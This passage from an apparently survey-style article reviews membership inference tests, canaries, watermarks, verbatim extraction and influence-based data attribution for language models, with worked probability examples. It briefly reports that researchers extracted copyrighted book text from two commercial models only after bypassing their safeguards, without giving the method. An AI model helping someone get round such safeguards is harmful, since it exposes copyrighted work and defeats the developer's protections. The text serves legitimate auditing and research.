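Even a perfect test would show only whether a particular text was in the training data, and a fact is usually spread over many texts. Suppose a corpus contains one fact in 1,000 differently worded sentences and another in 1,000 identical copies of a press release. The two facts appear equally often, but a test might flag the press release and miss all 1,000 sentences.

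Nik Khah found that the scores only weakly reflect the number of copies. He took sentences of 10 to 16 words from six classic novels and counted how often each occurred in the training data of OLMo 2. Most of his non-members were sentences of the same kind with one word replaced by a near-synonym, and he checked that the altered versions did not occur in the corpus. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the AUC of the loss was 0.66 for sentences with 1 to 9 copies, 0.59 for those with 10 to 99 and 0.57 for those with 100 to 999. These differences are within the margin of error, so the AUC was effectively flat from 1 to 999 copies. For twelve famous lines with a median of about 1,200 copies, the AUC was 0.83.

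In Hubble, by contrast, texts that appeared 64 times were almost always detectable. But Hubble's training data had 500 billion tokens, and the same relative frequency in OLMo 2's 4 trillion tokens would be about 500 copies. Nik Khah's sentences were also much shorter than most of Hubble's texts.

A second experiment removed differences between sentences by comparing two models on the same sentence. Nik Khah gave each of 747 sentences to an OLMo 2 model and a Pythia model of similar size, whose training data contained different numbers of copies of the sentence. If copies matter, the model trained on more of them should have the lower loss. Within each novel, the rank correlation between the difference in copies and the difference in loss was −0.08 for the 7-billion-parameter pair. The correlation has the expected sign, but the difference in copies accounts for less than 1% of the variation.

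The word replacements also had a flaw. In more than 90% of pairs, the model gave the original a lower loss than the altered version, apparently because the author's word was the better choice. The gap was about the same whether the original had occurred once or a hundred times. When Nik Khah compared the famous lines with newly composed prose instead of altered versions, the AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.94, although the model and the members were the same.

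### Near-copies

Web text is full of near-copies, such as a news agency story that dozens of newspapers print with small changes. If one version is in the training data, a test may flag another that is not. Liu, Liu and colleagues measured this with 200 groups of similar news stories in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026). They further trained Pythia-2.8B on news text and set the LiRA test's cutoff to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary non-members. The test then flagged 99.7% of the non-members that had a near-copy in the training data.

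Even after researchers deleted stories that shared at least 80% of their five-token sequences and retrained the model, a loss test with a nominal false positive rate of 5% flagged 92% to 99% of non-members that had a less similar near-copy in the training data. When the training data instead contained a paraphrase with few of the same words, the test flagged 10% of non-members.

The percentages would probably be lower for ordinary pretraining text, which leaves a much weaker trace than this extra training did. When there were no near-copies, LiRA could identify members of the extra training data almost perfectly, but it is far less accurate on pretraining data. However, the false positive rates in OLMo-Detect don't include errors on non-members that closely resembled training text, because its filter removed them.

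The same weakness appeared earlier in tests on image classifiers. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) describes a trial in which an auditor accuses a developer of training on private images. The developer can respond by showing the judge that the test also flags similar images that the developer certainly never used.

For someone interested in a fact, a positive result caused by a near-copy is only partly a false alarm, because the near-copy usually states the same fact. Liu, Liu and colleagues argue that a positive result can support the claim that the model was trained on some version of a text. But "some version" includes light edits and mostly excludes paraphrases, so it does not cover every statement of the fact.

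### The chance that a flagged text was used

The probability that a flagged text really was in the training data depends on how many of the tested texts were. If *u* is the share of tested texts that are members, *T* the true positive rate (the share of members that the test flags) and *F* the false positive rate, then:

*P*(member | flagged) = *uT* / (*uT* + (1 − *u*)*F*)

Suppose an auditor tests 10,000 passages, with *T* at 5% and *F* at 1%. PETAL achieved about these rates on WikiMIA with Pythia-6.9B, though the benchmark's newer non-members may have made PETAL look more accurate than it is.

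| Members among the passages | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Chance that a flagged passage is a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 99 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 90 | 36% |
| 5,000 | 250 | 50 | 83% |

In the middle row, nearly two-thirds of the flagged passages would not be members. A negative result would provide almost no information, because it would lower the chance that a passage is a member only from 10% to 9.6%.

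Near-copies in the training data make a flag even less reliable. Suppose a quarter of the non-members have a near-copy there, and the test flags these non-members as often as it flags members. The false positive rate rises from 1% to 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%. In the middle row, the test then flags 180 non-members instead of 90, and the chance that a flagged passage is a member falls from 36% to 22%.

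Stronger tests have the same difficulty. For one of Hayes and colleagues' models, 713 of the 1,000 texts that LiRA scored highest were members, but half of the texts in the pool were members. If only a tenth of the pool had been members, about 22% of the 1,000 would have been members at the same ratio of true-alarm rate to false-alarm rate. The calculation also assumes that *F* is known, and an auditor may have no reliable way to measure it for a closed model.

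### Testing many texts together

Weak evidence from individual texts adds up across many texts. *Dataset inference* compares a whole collection, such as one newspaper's archive, with similar texts that the developer certainly did not use. It combines several scores for each text and tests whether the two groups differ.

A rough calculation shows how much averaging scores over many texts can help. Suppose the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width, the AUC for a single text is 0.55, and the texts are independent. If the auditor averages the scores of *m* texts from each group, the AUC for the averages is Φ(0.126 × √*m*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is about 0.90 for 100 texts and above 0.99 for 500. Under these assumptions, an auditor can determine with near certainty whether an archive of several hundred articles was in the training data,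 even if the score is almost useless for a single article.

Averaging reduces random error but not bias. If the comparison texts are slightly newer or plainer in style than the texts being tested, adding more of both won't remove the difference, and it will make a wrong result look increasingly certain. Wu and Cao warn that irrelevant differences between the groups can lead to a high false positive rate.

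In principle, an auditor could use the same approach to get closer to a frequency, by collecting 10,000 passages that state a fact and estimating how many are members. If the test flags a share *r* of them, the estimated share of members is:

*u* = (*r* − *F*) / (*T* − *F*)

With *T* = 5%, *F* = 1% and *r* = 1.4%, the estimate is 10%, or 1,000 passages. Random variation in *r* alone gives a 95% range of about 400 to 1,600 passages. If the true value of *F* were 1.2%, the estimate would fall to about 530. Even an accurate estimate would leave out any statements of the fact that the auditor had not collected, and would count each passage once no matter how many times the developer repeated it in training.

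## Proving that a text was used: planted text, watermarks and extraction

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that even a more accurate membership test would not give outsiders a known false positive rate for a closed model. They study *training data proofs*, evidence that would convince a third party, such as a judge, that a developer trained a model on a particular text. They reject ordinary membership inference for this purpose but accept planted text, watermarks and the extraction of long passages.

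### The missing comparison

Suppose a newspaper finds that a model has an unusually low loss on one of its articles. This is evidence of training only if the same model, trained without the article, would probably have had a higher loss. Zhang and colleagues imagine that the developer collects the article along with everything else, then tosses a coin to decide whether to delete it before training. The false positive rate is the chance that the test flags the article even though the developer deleted it:

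*F* = *P*(test flags the article | training used everything except the article)

To measure *F*, the newspaper would have to repeat the training run many times without the article. It has neither the rest of the data nor the details of the training process, and even one run would cost far too much.

A test's false positive rate on other articles can differ from its rate on the article in question. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the article in question was not used, but random variation between training runs gives it a loss of 0 in half of runs and 1 in the other half. All other unused articles always have a loss of 1. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 never flags those other articles, so its false positive rate appears to be zero, but it is 50% for the article in question. The example is extreme, but Hayes and colleagues' results for a given text sometimes changed between training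 runs.

### Three substitutes and their faults

Texts written after the tested model's training cutoff are a common substitute for the missing model, but they have the same fault as WikiMIA's newer non-members.

Matthieu Meeus and others tried to remove the difference in dates by comparing scientific papers from the month before an open model's cutoff date with papers from the month after. Simple classifiers could not tell the two groups apart. Zhang and colleagues object that this only works for texts published just before the cutoff, which are unlikely to have left much of a trace. The developer may have last collected papers a year earlier, so that the training data contains thousands of older papers but none of those tested. Recent papers have also had less time to spread to other websites. The official cutoff date may also be wrong, since OpenAI has acknowledged that its training data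 can include some later text.

A third approach, from Pratyush Maini and others, compares published texts with the author's unpublished drafts, which no developer could have scraped. However, a finished article is usually more polished than its drafts, which alone may make it more predictable to a model.

Zhang and colleagues consider it a more serious fault that publishing a text changes what other people write. They imagine that J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne, and that a developer removes every excerpt of the novels from its training data. The model would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability than "Leo Osborne" in the published text, because it was trained on reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about Harry Potter. A fair comparison would require a version of the web in which everyone had written about Leo Osborne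 instead.

This would be a false accusation in a copyright case but, as with near-copies, it matters less to someone estimating exposure to a fact.

### The reply from dataset inference

Maini also co-wrote a reply, *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Maini and colleagues, 2025). The researchers accept that the original form of dataset inference can produce false accusations. They randomly divided one blogger's posts into groups and trained a model on one group. The test wrongly indicated that the model had been trained on another group, with p-values of 0.002 or less, because the posts differed slightly in topic.

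They generate the comparison text by training a language model on part of the author's writing, giving it the beginnings of other snippets and having it write new endings. They then use two classifiers to distinguish the real endings from the synthetic ones. One uses only the text, and the other also uses membership scores from the model being tested. If the second classifier does significantly better, the scores contain information beyond the wording, which suggests that the model was trained on the real endings.

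With this method, the p-value was 0.01 for blog posts used in training and 0.13 for unused ones. The method also correctly distinguished used from unused text in 16 parts of the Pile, at the usual threshold of 0.05. In four of those parts, the p-values for unused text were close to the threshold, from 0.06 to 0.09. Sixteen correct results are too few to establish a low false positive rate, because a test with a true rate of 17% would produce no false positives in 16 such trials about one time in 20.

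The synthetic endings largely solve the problem of comparing polished articles with rough drafts, but they don't remove the effect of publication. If other websites quoted a blog post, a model could recognise its real endings without being trained on the blog. The Pile results are somewhat reassuring, because much of the unused text was also public and other pages in the training data could have quoted it. The effect is probably small for an obscure blog and large for a famous novel.

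*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) analyzes inclusion in the training data as a medical researcher would analyze a treatment. When texts were not randomly assigned to the training data, it adjusts statistically for differences between members and non-members. This adjustment can only correct for differences that the researcher has measured.

### The rank test

Random assignment is possible if the publisher acts before the developer collects the text. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news organisation that adds a random nine-digit number to each article, chosen from *N* = 1,000,000,000 possibilities. A planted string like this is called a *canary*. Once the model is released, the publisher calculates the model's loss on each possible number and ranks the numbers from lowest loss to highest. If the developer trained the model on the article, the number that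 the publisher used should be near the top.

If training did not include the number, a high rank can only be luck, and the chance of it is easy to calculate. The finished model puts the *N* numbers in a fixed order. It may have strong preferences, perhaps for 123-456-789, but at most *k* numbers can be in the top *k* places. The publisher drew its number at random, and the draw did not affect the model, so the chance of having drawn one of those *k* is at most *k*/*N*. This is true of every model that training could have produced, so it remains true on average over all of them:

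*P*(rank ≤ *k* | training did not include the number) ≤ *k*/*N*

A nine-digit number has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of ranking first by luck, and at most a one-in-a-million chance of ranking in the top 1,000. A publisher who tolerates a 1% false positive rate can accept any rank in the top 10 million.

The publisher can compare the model's loss on the real number with its loss on 9,999 others drawn at random, instead of scoring all billion. If the model was not trained on the real number, each of the 10,000 is equally likely to have the lowest loss, so the real one has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ranking first.

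The calculation requires no second model and no similar texts. It also works when a model outputs some numbers more often than others, because this bias causes a false alarm only if the publisher happened to draw a favored number. But the draw must be random, and the publisher needs a record of it from before publication to convince a judge. The publisher must also choose *k* in advance and count every attempt, because running 100 independent tests, each with a false positive rate of 1%, gives a 63% chance of at least one false alarm.

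The string must not influence what other people write, so Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding it in the page's code, where only automated crawlers are likely to read it. Another website might still copy the whole page, so a positive result shows that the model was trained on the string, but not that the developer took it from the publisher's own site.

### How many copies a planted string needs

A random number that appears only once in the training data will rarely have a measurable effect on the model, so Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, add the same random string to many documents. They measure how many standard deviations the model's loss on that string falls below its average loss on other random strings. This test requires access to the model's token probabilities.

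In small models trained on 100 million tokens, the trace became stronger as more documents contained the string, but it grew little beyond 200 documents. Longer strings were easier to detect because averaging over more characters reduces random variation. With the number of copies fixed at 256, more training data weakened the trace and a larger model strengthened it.

Wei and colleagues then looked for strings that had entered a large model's training data by accident. Programmers often post *hashes*, which are long, random-looking codes computed from files. The researchers counted the hashes in the public training data of BLOOM and tested whether the hashes could be detected from the model. Hashes that occurred more than 90 times were reliably detectable at a threshold of two standard deviations. One 128-character hash reached ten standard deviations after 12 occurrences, while 32-character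 hashes gave strong results only after more than 100.

The number of times a hash occurred did not fully predict how strong a trace it left. Two of the longest hashes occurred many times but left weak traces, because they occurred mostly in a single document. A publisher should therefore spread the copies over many pages.

BLOOM was trained on about 366 billion tokens. If only relative frequency mattered, 90 occurrences would correspond to about 2,500 in a run of 10 trillion tokens. A larger model might need fewer, and a developer's filters might remove the strings.

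### Watermarks

A watermark follows the same principle but spreads the random choice through ordinary text. In one version, Wei and colleagues replace letters with characters that look identical, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin one, which changes the tokens the model receives without readers noticing. Each of 28 possible replacements can be on or off, giving 2²⁸, or about 268 million, patterns to draw from. Choosing a separate pattern for each word made the watermark about as detectable as a 20-character random string. However, when several publishers used the method independently, their watermarks weakened one another, and a developer could remove them all by converting the characters back.

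Another kind of watermark applies to text written by a language model. A secret random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the model picks green ones slightly more often than it otherwise would. In an example that Zhang and colleagues reproduce, a passage contains 28 green tokens where about 9 would be expected. The probability of this happening by chance is 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. A second model trained on enough of this watermarked text also begins to pick green tokens more often.

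The trace is much fainter in the second model than in the text itself. Zhang and colleagues report that researchers can detect it when as little as 5% of the training text has the watermark. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 5% is 500 billion tokens, far more than any newspaper has published. The method is better suited to a company that suspects a rival of training on answers from the company's own chatbot.

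### Extraction

Most texts already on the web contain no planted string. For these, Zhang and colleagues accept only *extraction* as proof, in which a model reproduces a long passage from a prompt that doesn't contain it. If a prompt has *U* plausible and about equally likely continuations, a model that was never trained on the passage would produce it with a probability of about 1/*U*. After *P* different prompts, the chance of at least one match is at most about *P*/*U*.

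If each of 50 tokens had only two plausible values, there would be 2⁵⁰ continuations, and the chance of a match within 1,000 prompts would be about one in a trillion. But nobody can measure *U*, the number of plausible continuations, exactly, and for some prompts it is tiny. "1 2 3 4" has one obvious continuation, so the output "5 6 7 8" is no evidence about a model's training data.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, checked how often their extraction test gives false positives on books the models weren't trained on. They gave models 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability of the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token.

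They then tested Llama 3.1 on books published after its training data ended. In one novel, every passage except the copyright notice and popular quotations was at least a trillion times less probable than the threshold. Like the first substitute that Zhang and colleagues reject, this comparison uses later texts, but the margin is much larger. A difference in date or style can produce an AUC of 0.6, but it is hard to see how it could make a passage a trillion times more probable.

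The method often misses books that were in the training data. The next table gives the share of each of two novels that Cooper and colleagues could extract with a probability of at least 1%. All three models were trained on Books3, which contains both novels.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1, 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
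| Pythia, 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

A failed extraction is very weak evidence that a developer did not use a book. Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim*, was a plaintiff in a copyright case against Meta.

Extraction can also succeed for a book the developer never used. Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, completed four short passages from *We Were Eight Years in Power*. They were famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, which the model had probably learned from other sources.

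Short matches are even less reliable. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) objects to a measure that counts every run of five or more matching words as extraction, because ordinary phrases can match by chance. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) proposes running the same measurement on books published after training to show how many matches are false alarms.

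### Extraction from commercial models

Extraction does not require token probabilities. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used only the text output of four commercial models available in August and September 2025. They supplied the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked the model to continue. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words.

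Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel when asked directly, and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 reproduced text from it only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards, and GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter. Most attempts with other books recovered 10% or less of the text.

The Leo Osborne objection has little force against these results. Fan pages and reviews can teach a model who Harry Potter is, but they don't contain thousands of consecutive words of the novel, so the developers must have trained on long stretches of the text, though perhaps from copies on websites rather than a collection of books. Ahmed and colleagues claim that a whole book was in the training data only where they recovered all of it. Otherwise, they make that claim only for the passages they recovered.

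A German court has accepted similar reasoning. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over song lyrics. According to SUISA's *Munich AI ruling in summary* (2025), very simple prompts were enough to make ChatGPT output complete lyrics. The court compared the outputs with the lyrics in the training data and ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were long and complex, according to PwC's *LG München*. It held that storing the lyrics in the model and delivering them to users were both acts of reproduction, according to Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (2025). The decision, which concerned GPT-4 and GPT-4o, is not final; Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending at a higher court.

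By contrast, the plaintiffs in the first two American cases to be decided on language model training did not demonstrate substantial extraction, as Ahmed and colleagues note.

### Completing text that was removed

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested whether extracting a text from a model shows that the model was trained on it. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. Given the first 25 tokens of a document, the model produced the next 25 exactly in 151,598 cases. They then deleted every exact copy of these 50-token sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them.

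Near-copies explain most of this result. An exact filter misses a version of the passage with one word changed, and the model can learn the passage from that version. When Liu and colleagues deleted any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a sequence, the share fell to about 1%. Much of what remained followed a pattern, such as counting in Roman numerals. The 40% is also not typical of ordinary text, because they chose sequences that the first model could already complete, which are the most likely to have many near-copies.

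Liu and colleagues also showed that a developer could exploit the gap. They took texts too recent to be in the models' original training data, including part of a newspaper article, and made as many as 2,000 damaged copies of each. In one version they replaced every second token with a random one, so no copy contained two consecutive tokens of the original. After a little extra training on these copies, a model with only half a billion parameters could complete the original exactly.

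In each of these experiments, the information was in the training data, so the extraction was not luck. The experiments also show that a developer could truthfully say, under a strict definition, that a passage was not in the data even though its model can recite it. Extraction is therefore evidence that the training data contained some version of the passage, which a search for the exact string could miss.

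### Memorised or merely predictable

Some completions require no copy of the passage at all. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, give the example of "The murder was committed by", followed by "John Doe". To filter out such cases, they compare how probable an ending *s* is after its own beginning *p* with how probable it is after other beginnings:

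Ratio = *P*(*s* | *p*) / average of *P*(*s* | *q*)

The average is over thousands of random beginnings *q* from the training data. If an ending has a probability of 0.2 after its own beginning and 0.1 on average after the others, the ratio is 2 and the ending is simply common. If the average is 0.0001 instead, the ratio is 2,000 and the model probably links the ending to its own beginning.

In the largest Llama and OPT models tested, 55% to 90% of the sequences that an ordinary extraction test counts as memorised failed this stricter test. The failure rate was highest for four-token names, which supports the preference for long passages in court. Tiwari and colleagues checked the ratio by retraining a small model 50 times, each time leaving out one sequence to measure how much that sequence had mattered. The ratio had a correlation of 0.71 with this direct measure.

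The method is useful for sorting sequences, but it is not a proof in the sense of Zhang and colleagues. It has no fixed false positive rate, and it requires token probabilities and beginnings that resemble the hidden training data. It can also mislead anyone trying to count facts. One of the sequences with the lowest ratios was "special prosecutor Leon Jaworski", which states a widely reported fact. A low ratio means that the model may not have needed that exact sequence, and is weak evidence of how often its training data stated the fact.

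### Planting text to calibrate a count

None of these proofs shows how often the text appeared in the training data. A successful rank test or extraction shows that some version of it appeared at least once, and the result may be the same for 100 copies as for 10,000.

Planted strings could provide the missing calibration. A group of publishers could put each of a set of random strings on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 pages, with perhaps 20 strings at each level, and test the next generation of models. If almost none of the strings on 100 pages passed the rank test and almost all of those on 1,000 did, the publishers would know roughly how many published copies leave a trace in that model. The Hubble experiment was similar, but its researchers controlled how many copies reached the model. The publishers would control only how many copies they published, so they would measure the combined effect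 of crawling, filtering, deduplication and memorisation, and could not separate them.

The calibration would apply only to models trained after the strings went online, and only to text like the strings. Hubble's results differed between kinds of text even with the same number of copies, and a random string repeated exactly has little in common with a fact that people word in many ways. Planting an invented fact in ordinary prose would be more realistic, but readers might repeat it, and then the publishers would no longer know how many copies existed.

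For models that already exist, the closest substitute for planted text is the hashes that Wei and colleagues found in BLOOM's data. These hashes are effectively random and have been on the web for years, so an auditor who can see a closed model's token probabilities could test whether it has memorised them. But the auditor would have to take the number of copies from an open corpus, and hashes occur mostly in code and technical forums. A developer may have filtered or repeated those sources differently from the news and encyclopedia articles that state most facts.

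## Data attribution: tracing an answer back to training text

A planted string or a long extract can show that some version of a text was in the training data, but not how much it contributed to a particular answer. *Data attribution* is an attempt to measure that contribution by giving every training text a score for a given output, such as "Princess Diana" in reply to a question about Prince Harry's mother.

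### Influence

The *influence* of a training text on an answer is the change in the answer's loss if the developer removed that text and trained the model again. If the loss rises, the text helped. Measuring this directly for a billion texts would take a billion training runs, so *influence functions* estimate it from a single trained model. They calculate what would happen if training gave the text slightly less weight:

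influence(*z*, *q*) = ∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *z* is the training text and *q* is the question with its answer. The gradient ∇*L*(*z*) shows how much the loss on *z* would change with a small increase in each of the model's weights, and ∇*L*(*q*) shows the same for the answer. If the two gradients point in similar directions, adjusting the weights to make the text more probable also makes the answer more probable.

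*H*, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the trained weights. Where the curve is steep, the rest of the training data holds a weight in place, and removing one text hardly moves it. Multiplying by *H*⁻¹ reduces the contribution of such weights. With *n* training texts, removing *z* raises the answer's loss by about 1/*n* of the influence. (Some papers put a minus sign in front, because they measure the effect of adding a text.)

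An invented model has two weights, with a curvature of 4 for the first and 1 for the second. The answer's gradient is (2, 1).

| Training text | Gradient | Score without *H* | Score with *H* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article stating that Diana was Harry's mother | (1, 2) | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2/4 + 2/1 = 2.5 |
| Page that repeats "his mother is" | (4, −1) | 8 − 1 = 7 | 8/4 − 1/1 = 1 |

The repetitive page ranks first when the Hessian is left out, but the article ranks first when it is included. If there were 1,000 training texts, removing the article would raise the loss on the answer by about 0.0025, and removing the page would raise it by 0.001.

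The Hessian of a large model has too many entries to compute, so practical methods approximate it. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence* that the formula also assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of language models. They add that the effect of removing one text varies between training runs, and that influence can miss the effects of groups of texts.

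The last problem matters most for estimating frequency. If 1,000 articles state a fact, removing any one of them barely changes the model, although removing all of them might erase the fact from it. Each statement of a fact can therefore have less influence when the fact appears more often.

### Fact tracing and keyword search

In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) posed the task of *fact tracing*, finding the training examples that taught a model a particular fact. To know which examples were correct, they further trained the language model mT5 on Wikipedia sentences labeled with the facts each one states. They tested only facts that mT5 got wrong before this training and right afterwards. For each fact, they mixed the sentences that state it with about 300 others and used each attribution method to rank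 them.

The baseline was BM25, a search formula that does not use the model. It ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives more weight to rare words. Methods were scored by *mean reciprocal rank*, the average of 1 divided by the position of the first correct sentence, so a method whose first correct sentence always came second would score 0.5. BM25 scored 0.78. TracIn, which compares gradients from several points in training and leaves out the Hessian, scored 0.62 at best.

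BM25 beat TracIn on real facts, but TracIn scored higher, 1.00 to 0.88, on invented facts whose subjects had several names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity". BM25's lead on real facts therefore depended partly on shared wording. *DATE-LM* (2025) similarly reports that attribution methods beat BM25 when the question and its source don't share the key words.

Ranking 300 sentences is also much easier than searching a corpus. *TRAK* (2023) introduced a faster approximation of influence and tested it on the same benchmark. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) repeated that test in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. TRAK scored 0.401 when ranking about 300 candidates but 0.001 when searching 19.6 million sentences.

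### TrackStar

Chang and colleagues' own method, TrackStar, works on a whole pretraining corpus. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on two passes over the English part of C4, which has 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages, then used TrackStar to score every passage for each of 5,415 facts.

TrackStar makes four changes to a plain comparison of gradients. It divides each entry in a gradient by that entry's typical size, so that a few very active weights do not dominate. It uses a random projection to compress each gradient from billions of numbers to 65,536, though the compressed gradients still take up 87 terabytes. It approximates the Hessian from the gradients of both the training passages and the test questions, which reduces the effect of anything the questions have in common, such as their template. Finally, it scales every gradient to length 1, because long passages would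 otherwise rank highly for almost any question.

To score the results, the researchers had another model judge whether the retrieved passages stated the fact. They also trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with a passage stating them in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
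|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11% |
| TrackStar without the Hessian | 0.252 | 39.3% | 1.95% |
| TrackStar without the Hessian or scaling | 0.003 | 1.5% | 0.04% |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that state a fact, but TrackStar's passages had about 2.5 times as much effect on the model as BM25's. Many of TrackStar's passages contained only one of the two names in the fact. For the fact that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model may sometimes guess from associations between names and nationalities. For a question about one man's native language, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a reasonable guess.

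The second measure, however, favours TrackStar, because the effect of one small training step depends mainly on how well the gradients of the passage and the answer match, and TrackStar chooses passages by a version of that match. The measure also shows what the finished model would learn next, which can differ from what it learned during training. If the model learned a fact from an article early on, training on that article again may have no further effect. Chang and colleagues suspect a similar effect for facts with at least 10,000 co-occurrences in C4, for which the share of influential passages that stated the fact fell.

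### Influence and frequency

A corpus count treats every statement of a fact as having the same effect. If some passages have far more effect than others, ten of them could matter more than a thousand ordinary mentions. The average difference in Chang and colleagues' test was much smaller. TrackStar's passages had 2.5 times the effect of BM25's, so ten of them would have the same effect as about 25 of BM25's.

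Influence also differs from exposure. The passage about the other Alemayehu raises the model's confidence in "Addis Ababa" without adding to the fact's exposure. An auditor also can't get a count by adding up TrackStar's scores, because the scaling gives two passages the same score if their gradients point in the same direction, even if one gradient is ten times as long as the other.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested how much a model depends on sentences that name both the subject and the object of a fact. They trained a small GPT-2-style model on English Wikipedia, then deleted every sentence they could find that named both parts of a fact the model had learned. For less common names, they also deleted sentences that named only one part. A second model trained on the remaining text scored 17.3% on 3,221 facts, compared with 20.5% for the first.

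The small difference is the net result of larger losses and gains. The first model answered correctly on about 660 of the facts. The second got 261 of these wrong but got roughly 160 others right, some of them because the deletions had removed a competing answer. Each model was trained only once, so some changes in both directions are probably due to chance. Even so, the second model still answered correctly on about 400 of the original facts after the deletion of nearly all the sentences that could have stated them. The test was multiple choice, so the model could have chosen some answers by association. When Kandpal and colleagues deleted the relevant documents and asked open questions, accuracy fell much more.

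For the 261 lost facts, the deleted sentences probably mattered, but other sentences often received higher influence scores. Among the ten most influential sentences for each fact, 19% named both the subject and the object, and 66% named only one. Some of the sentences that named only one had also been deleted, so not all of them were mistakes. Scaling gradients to length 1 also caused errors, because it favours very short texts. Fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22% of the sentences.

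### Why repetition makes sources harder to find

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of repetition. They gave Qwen3.5-4B extra training on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, and varied how many differently worded documents stated each fact. With one document per fact, TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, fewer than 10% of the right documents were among its top 50. EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian more closely, fell from 70% to 45%.

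Part of the cause is the usual loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to a token. Its gradient contains the factor 1 − *p*, which is only 0.01 when the model gives a token a probability of 0.99. The words that state a well-known fact therefore contribute almost nothing to the score, while less predictable words in the same document still affect it.

Yu and colleagues removed the factor by using the loss −log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. Together, these changes raised the average share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. The new loss also helped on Akyürek and colleagues' benchmark of real facts. When the researchers removed the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retrained the model, accuracy fell by 40% instead of 8%.

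These results suggest that the way researchers calculate influence partly explains the gap between passages that state a fact and passages that influence the model. However, the results come from extra training on small datasets and may not hold for pretraining.

Other retraining tests gave mixed results on whether removing influential texts has the predicted effect. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026), removing the top-ranked passages raised the model's loss on the sentences it had generated. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues studied whether models decline to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting the most influential 2.5% of the instruction examples, or doubling their weight, had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction.

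### OLMoTrace

Ai2's *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) connects a model's output to its training text without using gradients. It uses an infini-gram index to find the longest stretches of a response that occur word for word in the training data, and keeps those that are long or contain rare words. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them with BM25 by similarity to the whole conversation. For OLMo 2 32B, it searches 4.6 trillion tokens from every stage of training in about 4.5 seconds.

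In one example, the model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair". OLMoTrace highlighted the statement and showed documents containing the same words, usually with a link to the original web page. Users can then check where a claim may have come from, but Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the output. The model could have learned the fact from paraphrases, which an exact search misses. According to *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source of a piece of code first when the code's variables had been renamed.

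### Attribution through a substitute model

All of these methods need the training text, and the gradient methods also need the weights. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examine several kinds of limited access in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, but they exclude the case where the training data is hidden, because little of the attribution task remains without it.

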